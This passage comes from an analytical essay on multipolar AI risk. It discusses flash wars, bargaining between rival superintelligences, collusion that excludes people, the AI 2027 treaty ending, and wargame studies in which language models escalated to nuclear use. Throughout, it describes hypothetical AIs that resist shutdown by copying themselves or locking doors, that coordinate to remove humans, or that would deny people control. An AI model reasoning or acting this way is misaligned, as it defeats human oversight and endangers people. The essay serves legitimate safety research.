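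People could act more freely against a harm-averse system, because it would not hurt or threaten them to get its way. But it could resist without hurting anyone, for example by locking a door, moving a copy of itself elsewhere or persuading people to change their minds. If hospitals and farms depended on it, people might decide that switching it off would do them too much harm. Its rule against harm would not require it to return their influence, even if losing influence counts as a harm, because the loss was only a side effect of its useful work.

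How a slightly caring system would treat people depends on what it cares about. If it cares about their health and comfort, it might provide both but refuse to share control, because people make mistakes that damage both. If it cares about people getting what they want, it might let them run their own towns, schools and courts, since this would take few of its resources.

Leaving a gap in a swarm of solar collectors gives up a known and limited amount of energy, but people with real control over the machines could redirect everything the system has, or change its goals. If Bostrom is right that agents try to keep their present goals, a system that cares slightly about people would have a strong reason to refuse them that control.

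Even with several systems, one might hand its whole share of power to people. If it were one of ten equally powerful systems, people would hold a tenth of all power and could bargain with the other nine. But their share would shrink unless they used it about as quickly as their rivals used theirs. They would probably need help doing that from the system that gave them the power, and would then depend on it again.

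### Whether comfortable people without control would have suffered a catastrophe

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that prosperous people could keep their formal authority after losing real influence. Parliaments might still pass laws on parks and public holidays while machines decided how to use nearly all the energy. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends partly on which kinds of influence matter.

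Those who think it would be a catastrophe doubt that the comfort could last. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing takes substantial resources by global standards, so people who can't defend their claim to them could eventually die out. Others would object even if the comfort lasted forever, because they value self-government for its own sake. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues compare people in the most extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm.

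On the other side, Davidson argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to AI that served them better than they serve themselves. His argument is about aligned AI, so it doesn't support handing control to misaligned superintelligences. A more modest defence of losing influence would be that most people in history had almost no influence over their rulers, and many still had lives worth living. Someone who cares only about how well people live might accept having as little influence over AI rulers.

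But rulers in the past needed their subjects. A king who let his peasants starve lost farmers and soldiers, so even people without a vote had some protection. Comfortable people in a machine economy would have lost that protection too. Their comfort would last only as long as it served the systems' goals, unless competition left some systems with enough concern to keep people at a fixed standard of living. In that case, the comfort might last for a very long time, and Mowshowitz would be wrong about survival.

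## The flash war: people harmed in conflicts between machines

People who had lost their influence but lived comfortably could still die in a war between the machines. Critch describes such a "flash war" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Two countries each develop AI to monitor the other's weapons, such as nuclear arsenals or fleets of autonomous weapons. Neither plans to attack, but each wants to deter the other by being able to detect an attack and retaliate.

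In one version, each country sets its system to respond automatically to a perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and the enemy's allies. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In the other version, human officials watch the system's output, but their governments have publicly told them to retaliate with the same force. A malfunction gives one team of officials false information, and again everyone dies.

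Officials do sometimes doubt an alarm. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Human judgement may therefore be a better safeguard than Critch's second version suggests, as long as people have a few minutes and an independent way to check the alarm. They might have neither if superintelligences supplied all their information.

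Critch accepts that one could call both wars accidents, and that more reliable detection would make them less likely. But he also considers the mutual threats an essential cause. A false alarm leads to catastrophe only because each country has threatened to annihilate the other if attacked, and they rely on these threats because they distrust each other and have no good way to de-escalate. As in the Production Web, replacing one participant would not remove the danger.

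Suppose each warning system has a 1 per cent chance a year of raising a false alarm that starts a war. With two systems, the chance of war within 50 years is about 63 per cent. Making both ten times as reliable reduces it to about 10 per cent, but if ten rivals each have one of these improved systems, it is about 39 per cent. Better detection would delay a war, while threatening less destruction would make each false alarm less deadly.

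Critch thinks a flash war might be more likely than a slow war to end in extinction, because a slow war would give people more chances to propose peace. But slow wars can also kill everyone. He imagines a world war in which each side reluctantly builds more and more robots to kill the other side's citizens and leaders, until nobody is left.

### What stopped the flash crash

The term "flash war" recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. In a joint report that September, staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the fall to a large order on a day when traders were already nervous.

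At 2.32 in the afternoon, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in any lasting buyers, so the program sold even faster.

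The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. At one point the Dow Jones index of leading shares was nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 per cent, below its previous close.

Then the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price of the futures steadied and began to rise. Many individual shares kept falling for several minutes because firms had switched off their trading programs, and some sold for a cent. By three o'clock most prices were close to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

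The inquiry's account may be incomplete. In 2015, US authorities accused a London trader, Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. Either way, programs following their ordinary rules made the fall much worse.

The pause worked because all trading in those futures passed through one exchange, which could stop everyone at the same moment. Countries at war have no such exchange, and no one can cancel a missile strike after it happens. If one country holds its fire for five seconds to check an alarm, its enemy can use the time to destroy its weapons, so neither wants to stop unless it is sure the other has stopped too.

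Superintelligences might be able to negotiate an end to a war that is too fast for human diplomacy, because five seconds could be long enough for them to exchange messages and discover the mistake. But they would need a channel that both sides already trusted.

### Why capable systems would fight at all

Superintelligences would know that war destroys things both sides could have used. The political scientist James Fearon started from this point in his 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war*, which asks why rational opponents don't agree beforehand on the settlement a war would produce.

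Suppose two systems, Red and Blue, both want an energy source worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 in the fighting, whoever wins. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each. Any peaceful split that gives Red between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. This holds whatever they want the energy for, so having different goals is not enough to make them fight.

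Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose Red thinks there is an even chance that Blue has a hidden advantage, which would raise Blue's chance of winning to 0.8. With the advantage, Blue would get 0.7 from war and would refuse anything less. Red could offer 0.7, which Blue would accept in either case, and keep 0.3. Or it could offer slightly more than 0.4. Blue will accept that if it has no advantage, leaving Red almost 0.6, but will fight if it has one, leaving Red 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The low offer gives Red about 0.35 on average, which is more than 0.3, so Red will make it despite the even chance of war.

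Blue can't solve this by saying it is strong, because it would say so even if it were weak. It may also be unwilling to prove its strength. If its advantage is a secret way into Red's computers, showing it to Red would let Red block it.

A shift in power can cause war even when both sides know everything. Suppose Blue is building machines that will raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. Once they are built, Blue could get 0.8 of the energy by fighting, so it would leave Red with at most 0.2. Red can get 0.4 by fighting now. Blue would willingly promise Red half of the energy for ever, since Blue would then keep 0.5 instead of the 0.4 it would get from an immediate war. But Blue will have a reason to break the promise once it is stronger, and Red knows this. Handing over some energy now would not help much either, because Blue could seize it later.

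In this example, Red prefers to fight whenever the shift is larger than the 0.2 that the two sides would together lose in a war, so it would not fight over a rise from 0.5 to 0.65. Superintelligences that could improve themselves quickly might cause larger shifts than countries usually do. They might also lose less in a war, since a system can keep copies of itself in many places. If each side lost only 0.01 by fighting, any shift above 0.02 would be enough.

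### How much people's lives would count

So far, none of these sums includes harm to people. The loss of 0.1 covers damage to whatever Red and Blue care about, such as their factories and computers. Human deaths add to that loss only if Red or Blue cares about them.

The table shows what happens if each system treats the expected deaths as an additional loss.

| Weight each system gives to the deaths | Splits both prefer to war (Red's share) | Shift in power needed to cause war |
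|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 to 0.6 | More than 0.2 |
| One millionth | Practically the same | Practically the same |
| 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.65 | More than 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 | More than 0.4 |

To prevent the war over Blue's rise to 0.9, each system would have to value the people at risk at a tenth or more of everything in dispute. Slight care is much weaker than this. It might save people if sparing them took a billionth of a system's resources, but avoiding a war could mean giving up half of what the system would otherwise get.

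If only Red cares about the deaths, Blue can also exploit that concern. A Red that gives the deaths a weight of 0.2 will accept as little as 0.2 of the energy to avoid war, so Blue can demand more. Blue could even place its computers in cities so that Red would hesitate to attack them.

A harm-averse system would not threaten to annihilate a population, because carrying out the threat would use people's deaths as a means. Two such systems would therefore not start Critch's war in the form he describes. They could still bomb power stations that supplied each other's computers, even if patients died when hospitals lost power, because those deaths would be side effects.

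### Whether very capable systems could verify their way to peace

A more hopeful view is that superintelligences would be much better than governments at proving things to one another. They could remove private information by letting rivals inspect their forces, and make promises binding by changing their own programs. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider similar possibilities for countries that use advanced AI. AI could monitor arms control agreements, reduce the misperceptions that lead to war, and perhaps let countries make credible promises that they otherwise could not.

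If this worked perfectly, it would remove both obstacles above. Blue could prove that it would still give Red half after becoming stronger, so Red would have no reason to attack, although such a deal might exclude humans.

But AI power is difficult to inspect. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI as easily as planes or missiles, and that current tests of its abilities are imprecise. A country might also enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already broken into its computers. Each side could then expect to win. Superintelligences would have better tests, but their rivals would be just as capable and have equally good ways to hide things. Red might inspect the program that Blue shows it and still not know whether Blue keeps another copy elsewhere.

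Verification could also come too late. Suppose Blue's chance of winning rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9 over a year. If Red waits three months for an inspection system and it works, Red gets half. If it fails, Red can still fight, but fighting will then be worth only 0.3, down from 0.4 at the start. Red should therefore wait only if inspection has a better than even chance of working. If the system takes six months to build, the chance must be better than two in three.

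Fear of a shift in power can be enough to cause war. Rendall and colleagues describe a worry that AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the rival unable to retaliate. They note that Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent this, even against a superintelligence, but add that leaders who feared a first strike might still be quick to shoot in a crisis. In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a scenario for the coming years, a war starts merely because a country expects its rival to gain an advantage in AI.

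These examples concern human leaders, who may panic or misjudge a threat. Superintelligences would probably make fewer such mistakes, which makes wars like Critch's less likely between them. But clear judgement doesn't prevent war in the case of the shift in power, where Red attacks because it has calculated correctly.

### Wargames with language models

No one can test how superintelligences would behave in a crisis, but several researchers have put language models into simulated crises. These models learn from human writing, including a lot about Cold War strategy, so their choices may partly imitate what people have written about war.

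*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations with eight imaginary nations over 14 days. The researchers tested five models. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers told the models in the prompts that their actions would have real consequences. All five models showed some escalation, even when the simulation began without a conflict, and it was often sudden and hard to predict. The models tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

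A small change in the instructions can greatly reduce escalation. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model, Mistral-7B. They scored each action from −2 for the most peaceful to 60 for a nuclear attack. When they asked the model to write down ways to de-escalate before it acted, the average score fell from 6.37 to 2.76, a drop of 57 per cent, and nuclear attacks disappeared. Making the model's output less random cut the score by 48 per cent. Scores still rose over the 14 days, and the experiment didn't measure whether peaceful nations achieved their goals. The remedy also depends on someone who wants peace writing the instructions, which might not happen with misaligned superintelligences.

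Newer models escalated much further in the tournament reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn, each side announced what it intended to do and then, without seeing the other's choice, chose an action that could differ from its announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

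Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Without one, it was usually restrained and lost every game. With one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 per cent of the games. In scenarios about a rising and a declining power, the models argued in every game for acting before the balance shifted. This fits the bargaining model but is weak evidence for it, because the models had been told that the opportunity might not come again.

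Payne also built a malfunction into the game. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of turning into a more severe one, and the opponent couldn't tell that the change was accidental. The models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Payne attributes two of these wars to the malfunction, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as deliberate choices. In both, GPT-5.2 had already chosen an extreme threat or a large nuclear campaign, which the malfunction turned into total war. This is close to Critch's explanation, in which the malfunction is deadly because the threats are already in place.

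The rules help explain why the models escalated so much. The side that took the more severe action generally gained territory, and the side with enough territory won. Civilian deaths didn't affect the result. The players also had no way to sign an agreement and check that the other side kept it, so the tournament couldn't test whether capable systems would use verified agreements to make peace.

The models were much more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 written scenarios and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

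The two results are closer than they look. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 32 decisions. If each decision carried a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it. The reward for escalation and the pressure of an opponent's moves probably explain much of the remaining difference.

The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. The models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea but only 10 per cent when advising the United States. The study had no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether experts would have been more cautious or more consistent.

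One experiment tested more directly whether human deaths enter a model's reasoning. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. Launching a nuclear weapon always won the game, and the instructions never mentioned civilians or ethics. Five of the models launched in most runs of every scenario.

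Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more hesitant. In one scenario its country was so far ahead that it would win without a strike, but the model still launched in 40 per cent of runs in English. It launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral words such as "genocide" or "civilians", and in 11 of the 17 where it didn't. Touchent chose the words after reading the reasoning and can't say whether moral thinking caused the restraint or only accompanied it.

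When the instructions were in Japanese, the same model never launched in that scenario and mentioned moral considerations in most runs. Claude's concern for people's lives seems to have depended partly on the language it was using, whereas the bargaining model assumes that a system gives those lives a fixed weight.

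## Rival systems in balance: whether people would be protected or left out

If no superintelligence could defeat the others, they would have to coexist. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in a draft paper that people would be safer among them than under a single system. In their thought experiment, each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that it shares humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. If a large number survive, about a tenth will be aligned, so people will almost certainly have some powerful advocates.

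Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the world with many systems, though their main worry about it is a long war in which people die as bystanders. The thought experiment assumes that people would be safe if a tenth of the systems were aligned, but that would not protect them from shared harms such as waste heat. It also assumes that similar training would not make the systems all aligned or all misaligned.

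If every system is misaligned, people have no advocates in either world, unless some of the systems happen to care slightly about them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's remaining argument is that a weak party can still have influence as a member of a coalition, as small states often do in international politics.

### When a weak party matters

Suppose people hold 1 per cent of all power, the superintelligences share the rest equally, and any coalition with more than half gets its way. The table shows how often people's 1 per cent would decide the result if each superintelligence chose a side at random.

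| Number of systems | Share of power each holds | How often people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | Never |
| 10 | 9.9% | 25% |
| 11 | 9% | Never |

When ten systems split evenly, each side has 49.5 per cent and needs people's 1 per cent to win. With ten systems, people would therefore decide the result as often as any one system, although each system is almost ten times as strong. With eleven systems, one side always has at least six, or 54 per cent, so neither side has a reason to seek people's help.

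Superintelligences would not choose sides at random, so all ten might take the same side on whether to build on people's farmland.

The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, of north-eastern North America show how much a weak party can gain from a balance between rivals, and how it can lose that position. From 1701 they stayed largely neutral between Britain and France, and for about half a century both powers courted them with gifts and trade. They lost much of their leverage when France gave up its territory in the region in 1763. In 1783, Britain made peace with the United States in a treaty that handed over land where Britain's native allies lived and did not mention them.

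The Haudenosaunee were skilled diplomats who understood both empires well. People might not understand superintelligences nearly as well. A reader's summary of *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* describes the leader of a developing country who tries to play two industrial powers against each other. The two powers communicate better with each other than with the leader and soon see through the plan.

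### How one system could end the balance

A balance would protect nobody if the leading system could destroy its rivals before they could defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model depends on three periods. The lag is the time between the leader starting its development and a rival starting its own. The attack time is how long a developed system needs to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an unprepared rival. The defence time is how long a developed system needs to make itself safe from such an attack.

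Call these periods *L*, *A* and *D*, and let *T* be the time each system takes to become able to attack or defend. The leader can strike at time *T* + *A*, and the rival is safe at time *L* + *T* + *D*. *T* appears in both sums, so it cancels out, and the leader prevails if *A* is less than *L* + *D*. The table gives some examples in months.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Lag plus defence time | Result |
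|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 | Balance |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 8 | Leader prevails |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | Leader prevails |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Leader prevails |

In the last row, defence takes longer than attack, so the leader would prevail however short the lag was.

Slowing attack and defence equally can preserve the balance, because the rival's lag behind the leader stays the same. For example, suppose an attack takes 10 months, a defence takes 5, and the rival starts its defence 6 months after the leader starts its attack. The leader then strikes a month before the rival is safe. If a shortage of computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 15 months and the rival is safe after 13.5.

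Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope for a balance, but they argue provisionally that the leader would prevail. They think much of the fighting would be between computer systems, where attackers tend to have the advantage unless defenders invest heavily. If a program has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the defender has only a 1 per cent chance of having fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender finds 99 flaws, that chance rises to 99 per cent.

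The more systems there are, the harder it is for one to defeat all the others. A leader with an independent 80 per cent chance of defeating each of nine rivals would have only a 13 per cent chance of defeating them all, and any survivors could retaliate. A system might also not know whether it was the leader, and if it attacked while an unknown rival was ahead, that rival could strike first.

The model's simplest version assumes that the leader attacks as soon as it can and that bargaining fails, for reasons like those that can make war between machines rational. Later versions let each system weigh the risk of attacking. Human leaders have sometimes held back. For example, the United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union tested one and did not use them to take over the world. Wu (2022) adds in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI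 Competition*, that a rival needs only enough strength to resist, which usually takes less time to build than the strength to dominate.

### How close developers are now

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the lag between developers to be shorter when more of them compete, because together they fill in the gaps between levels of ability. The lag could be longer if ability grew in unpredictable jumps. Several companies now compete to build the most capable models, which suggests that the lag is fairly short.

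A short lag between today's models would be only weak evidence about superintelligences. Whether a rival seven weeks behind the leader could defend itself depends on how long attack and defence take, which nobody knows. The rival would be safe if an attack took six months and a defence took three, but not if an attack took one week. Rankings of models also depend largely on tests, which may be poor measures of how well the models could protect their own computers, and companies may have stronger models that they haven't released.

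A system that improved itself could also turn a short lead into a large gap in ability. The AI researcher Beren Millidge, writing in January 2026, thought this fairly unlikely because training a new model takes about three to six months, so a system with a six-month lead would have time for only one or two rounds of improvement. He accepted that future systems might learn to improve without training a new model each time, and could then pull ahead much faster.

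### What a balance would protect

Millidge sees several advantages in a world with many systems. Developers can learn from the first systems and make later ones better, whereas people who build a single all-powerful system have to get its goals right the first time. Developers of many systems also have less reason to rush, because being a few months behind would lose them some customers rather than control of the future.

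This argument is persuasive while people are still building the systems and can correct their mistakes. It offers less hope once several misaligned superintelligences exist, because they could treat an aligned newcomer as a threat. If the newcomer started two years after the others and they could attack within six months, it would need one of them to protect it until it could defend itself.

Millidge also argues that one dangerous system need not cause a catastrophe if defence is about as easy as attack. Societies survive having criminals because enough other people cooperate to stop them. But in his argument, the systems that stop the dangerous one are aligned. Indifferent systems would stop a rival from attacking their data centres, but they would have no reason of their own to stop it from releasing a disease that harmed only people.

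### Whether the systems would agree with one another

If the systems distrusted one another enough, people might benefit from their rivalry. The engineer Eric Drexler has long argued that advanced AI systems need not collude against people. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and he reprinted the list in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

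Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that have similar histories and compatible goals, can communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and can observe one another's actions. It is harder if one dissenter can ruin the plan. If each of 20 systems has an independent 95 per cent chance of joining an agreement and all 20 must join, the chance of success is about 36 per cent. With 100 systems, it is less than 1 per cent.

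Leaving people out would probably not require all 20 systems to agree. If 15 were enough, the chance that people would be left out would be more than 99.9 per cent. The systems that refused would help people only if they were willing and able to resist the others.

Drexler is also writing about systems whose designers decide what each one knows and which others it can contact. Independent superintelligences would make those decisions themselves. There might be only a few of them, with similar training, and they would have good reasons to communicate and trade. Drexler himself lists these as conditions that make collusion likely. Even simple pricing programs have sometimes learned to keep prices high together without anyone telling them to.

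Yudkowsky expects the systems to reach an agreement that excludes people. In *AGI Ruin*, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, and thinks they would naturally cooperate with one another "but not with humanity". An agreement is safer if each party can predict whether the others will keep it. Superintelligences might be able to predict this by studying one another's programs, but people couldn't reliably do the same, so they would have to rely on a superintelligence's promise.

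In his example, one system has the secret goal of making staples, and the system that checks its designs has the secret goal of making paperclips. Although their goals have nothing in common, the designer could commit to sharing the universe equally with any checker that approved its designs. If the checker could verify that commitment, it would gain by approving a design that harmed people.

In an online exchange with Yudkowsky, Drexler objected that ruling out promising approaches to safety would take something like a theorem, and that general claims about clever systems were not enough. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect a formal proof, since some possible group of 20 superintelligences would certainly fail to cooperate. But if all 20 could do better by cooperating, he thought it arrogant for people to assume they could stop minds much cleverer than their own from finding a way to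 do so.

Yudkowsky accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world a few months later. Drexler's answer was to use them to build strong defences while people could still move first and had far more resources. So they disagree partly about whether people could prepare in time. Once several misaligned superintelligences are independent, the opportunity Drexler describes has largely passed.

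### Why rivals might still share an interest in removing people

Another participant in the exchange doubted that the systems would have any more reason to cooperate with one another than with people. If two systems each wanted the whole universe, anything one gained would be a loss to the other. Any alliance between them would be temporary, and either would be just as likely to ally with people.

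But two systems that both want the whole universe can still both gain by removing people. Suppose Red and Blue are equally strong, and people have a 10 per cent chance of switching both of them off. If the systems leave people alone, each has a 45 per cent chance of eventually getting the universe. If they remove people and then toss a coin for it, each has a 50 per cent chance. Removing people therefore raises each system's chance by 5 percentage points.

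Red might do even better by joining with people to defeat Blue. People would have to contribute something Blue couldn't match, and Red would have to be confident that they wouldn't switch it off afterwards. People would also have to be confident that Red would keep its promises once Blue was gone. Such an alliance is possible, but if Red and Blue could inspect each other, an alliance between them would be easier to arrange.

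Superintelligences might not be able to inspect each other very well. This would weaken Yudkowsky's argument, but it wouldn't necessarily be good for people. Systems that can't trust one another are more likely to go to war, and people could die in the fighting, but if the systems can trust one another, they are more likely to make peace at people's expense. People's best chance may be a cold peace, in which the systems avoid war out of fear but don't trust one another enough to combine.

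### The treaty in "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes in detail a peace between rival AIs that harms people. In one of its two endings, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned superintelligence, and each country fears the other's weapons. The two systems negotiate a treaty to jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, that will replace them both. Under the treaty, new computer chips will shut down permanently if anyone tries to run a different AI on them.

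Consensus-1's goals are a compromise between those of the two systems that designed it, but people in both countries celebrate because they believe it will serve both nations and prevent a war. It gradually takes control of both countries' automated weapons. Later it covers plains and ice caps with factories and solar panels, building around the places where people live, until it finds people too much of an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons.

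Consensus-1 is indifferent. A harm-averse system might have built the same factories but would not have used the weapons. Kokotajlo does not expect systems like Consensus-1 to hate anyone. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarises his view as being that AI would take over because it could pursue its goals better without people. He puts the chance of a better future, in which countries make verifiable agreements about AI, at roughly 25 to 30 per cent.

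The treaty does prevent war between the two countries, as intended. The story also shows how two rivals could become a single system by agreement, without either defeating the other. A multipolar world might therefore protect people only temporarily, even if no attack ever succeeded. But because the story is invented, it can show only that such a settlement makes sense, not that it is likely. For the settlement to happen, the two systems must be able to build a successor that both trust, and every human government must fail to notice the successor's goals.

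### Giving AI systems a stake in human law

People might avoid being left out if AI systems had more to gain from doing business with them than from removing them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose bringing this about by giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights, although they aren't human and often have goals that differ from their customers'.

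Salib and Goldstein start with a world in which AI systems have no rights. The table shows the value that people and an AI would each get from attacking or staying peaceful.

| | AI attacks | AI stays peaceful |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| People stay peaceful | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people are peaceful, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking back and nothing by staying peaceful. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and so do people. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides end up with 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000 each.

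A promise not to switch the AI off might not help. People who make this promise only lose by keeping it, so the AI has reason to expect them to break it. The same doubt would apply if superintelligences promised not to harm people.

Trade is different because both sides gain from it and would lose those gains if one destroyed the other. Suppose peaceful trade would eventually be worth another 5,000 to each side. If both stay peaceful, each now gets 8,000, more than the 5,000 it could get by attacking. But an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking them first. Peace and war are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects of the other.

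With these numbers, the AI does better by staying peaceful if it thinks people are more than 25 per cent likely to do the same. The table shows how this threshold changes with the value of future trade.

| Value of future trade to the AI | Chance of peaceful people it needs |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | More than 11% |
| 5,000 | More than 25% |
| 2,500 | More than 67% |
| 2,000 or less | Peace is never better |

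Salib and Goldstein think giving AI systems legal rights could help by making trade possible and by showing the systems that people intend to keep the peace. They expect trade to remain worthwhile for a long time, because superintelligences would have better uses for their time than many of the jobs people do. They also accept that the rights would do little good once people had nothing useful left to sell, as happened to Yudkowsky's horses when their work became worth less than their hay.

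Having several superintelligences makes this problem worse. An AI that could trade only with people would lose all its trade by destroying them, but one that could also trade with nine other superintelligences would lose only its trade with people. Salib and Goldstein make the related point that AI systems able to coordinate easily with many copies of themselves might no longer have an incentive to keep the peace with people.

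Several superintelligences might share an interest in keeping the law that protects people's property. If ten systems own land and machines under that law and one seizes a human's farm, the other nine may wonder whether their own property is next. They might defend the farmer to preserve a rule that protects them.

But the systems could also adopt a rule that protected only owners who could retaliate. European empires often recognised one another's claims in North America while taking land from the people who lived there. The systems would have the most reason to keep human law if it was hard to replace, for example because they had signed millions of contracts under it and couldn't agree on a substitute. They would have little reason to keep it if they could write and enforce a new legal code in a week.

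### What people could threaten

At first, people would control things the systems needed, such as power stations, chip factories and the workers who maintain them. People could threaten to withhold these unless they were included in any agreement among the systems. That threat would weaken as the systems built their own supplies. People's place in an agreement would then last only if something else made the systems respect it.

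Being able to threaten the systems can also make people less safe. In the example of Red and Blue, the two systems gained by removing people because people had a 10 per cent chance of switching them off. Without that chance, the systems would lose this reason to remove people, though they might still want people's land. But people who gave up the ability to switch the systems off would also have less to bargain with.

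A threat to retaliate only if attacked would be safer. Suppose people could reliably destroy a tenth of what the systems owned, but would do so only if the systems attacked. The systems would then benefit from removing people only if they gained more than that tenth. Some small countries that could not win a war protect themselves in a similar way, by ensuring that an invader would suffer heavy losses. People probably could not do the same for long against superintelligences, which could look for ways to disable the weapons first. The systems might also doubt that people would use the weapons only in retaliation.

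### What people could offer

Keeping a promise to people who are too weak to enforce it might make a system seem more trustworthy to its rivals. But this would be useful evidence only if a dishonest system would behave differently. Leaving people a few cities would take so few resources that a system planning to cheat its rivals could do it too.

People might also act as neutral referees, since they would be too weak to seize anything. However, a referee has to understand what it is judging. People could perhaps watch over a physical border or a sealed store of weapons, but they couldn't easily tell whether one superintelligence's program was deceiving another. The systems could build a simple machine that both had inspected to do most of the refereeing.

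A more promising possibility is that at least one system cares about people and bargains on their behalf. In an earlier example, a planet with ten systems stayed cool only if all ten limited their heat, which was very unlikely if each had to care about people to do so. With an enforceable agreement, one caring system could be enough. Suppose each system needs one unit of resources to limit its heat, and the caring system values a livable Earth at 12 units. It could limit its own heat and give each of the other nine slightly more than one unit to do the same. This would take slightly more than 10 units in all, which is less than a livable Earth is worth to it.

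Heat would be a good subject for such an agreement because the systems could measure it from a distance, without having to trust one another's programs. The caring system could pay monthly, so any system that broke the agreement would lose its remaining payments.

The caring system would have to care much more than the systems in Christiano's argument, which might give up only a billionth of their resources. Its rivals could also exploit its concern by demanding more than they would lose by holding back, or by planning extra factories just to be compensated for not building them. And if another system wanted people gone, it could offer the rest resources to let the planet overheat. What happened to people would then depend on which of the two was willing to offer more.

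People could survive under such an agreement without being parties to it. If the systems later renegotiated, people would have no vote on the new terms.

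## Pricing programs and simulated fisheries: how groups of AI agents behave

Nobody can observe superintelligences making agreements at people's expense, but economists have observed much simpler programs competing to set prices. Although nobody told these programs to cooperate or to harm customers, in many of the experiments they kept prices high and customers paid more.

### How programs learned not to undercut each other

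Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 unit of money to make. If each firm chose its most profitable price for the current round, taking the other's price as given, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92, the monopoly price.

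Each firm's program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It could choose from 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous round, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. It kept an estimate of future profit for every price in every situation, 3,375 estimates in all. After each round, it moved the estimate for the situation and price it had just used part of the way towards the profit it had just made plus 0.95 times its highest estimate for the new situation. It chose prices at random at first, then more and more often chose the price with the highest estimate.

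On a scale where 0 per cent is competitive profit and 100 per cent is monopoly profit, the programs' profits ended up between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on how quickly they learned and how long they experimented. The average in the main experiment was 85 per cent.

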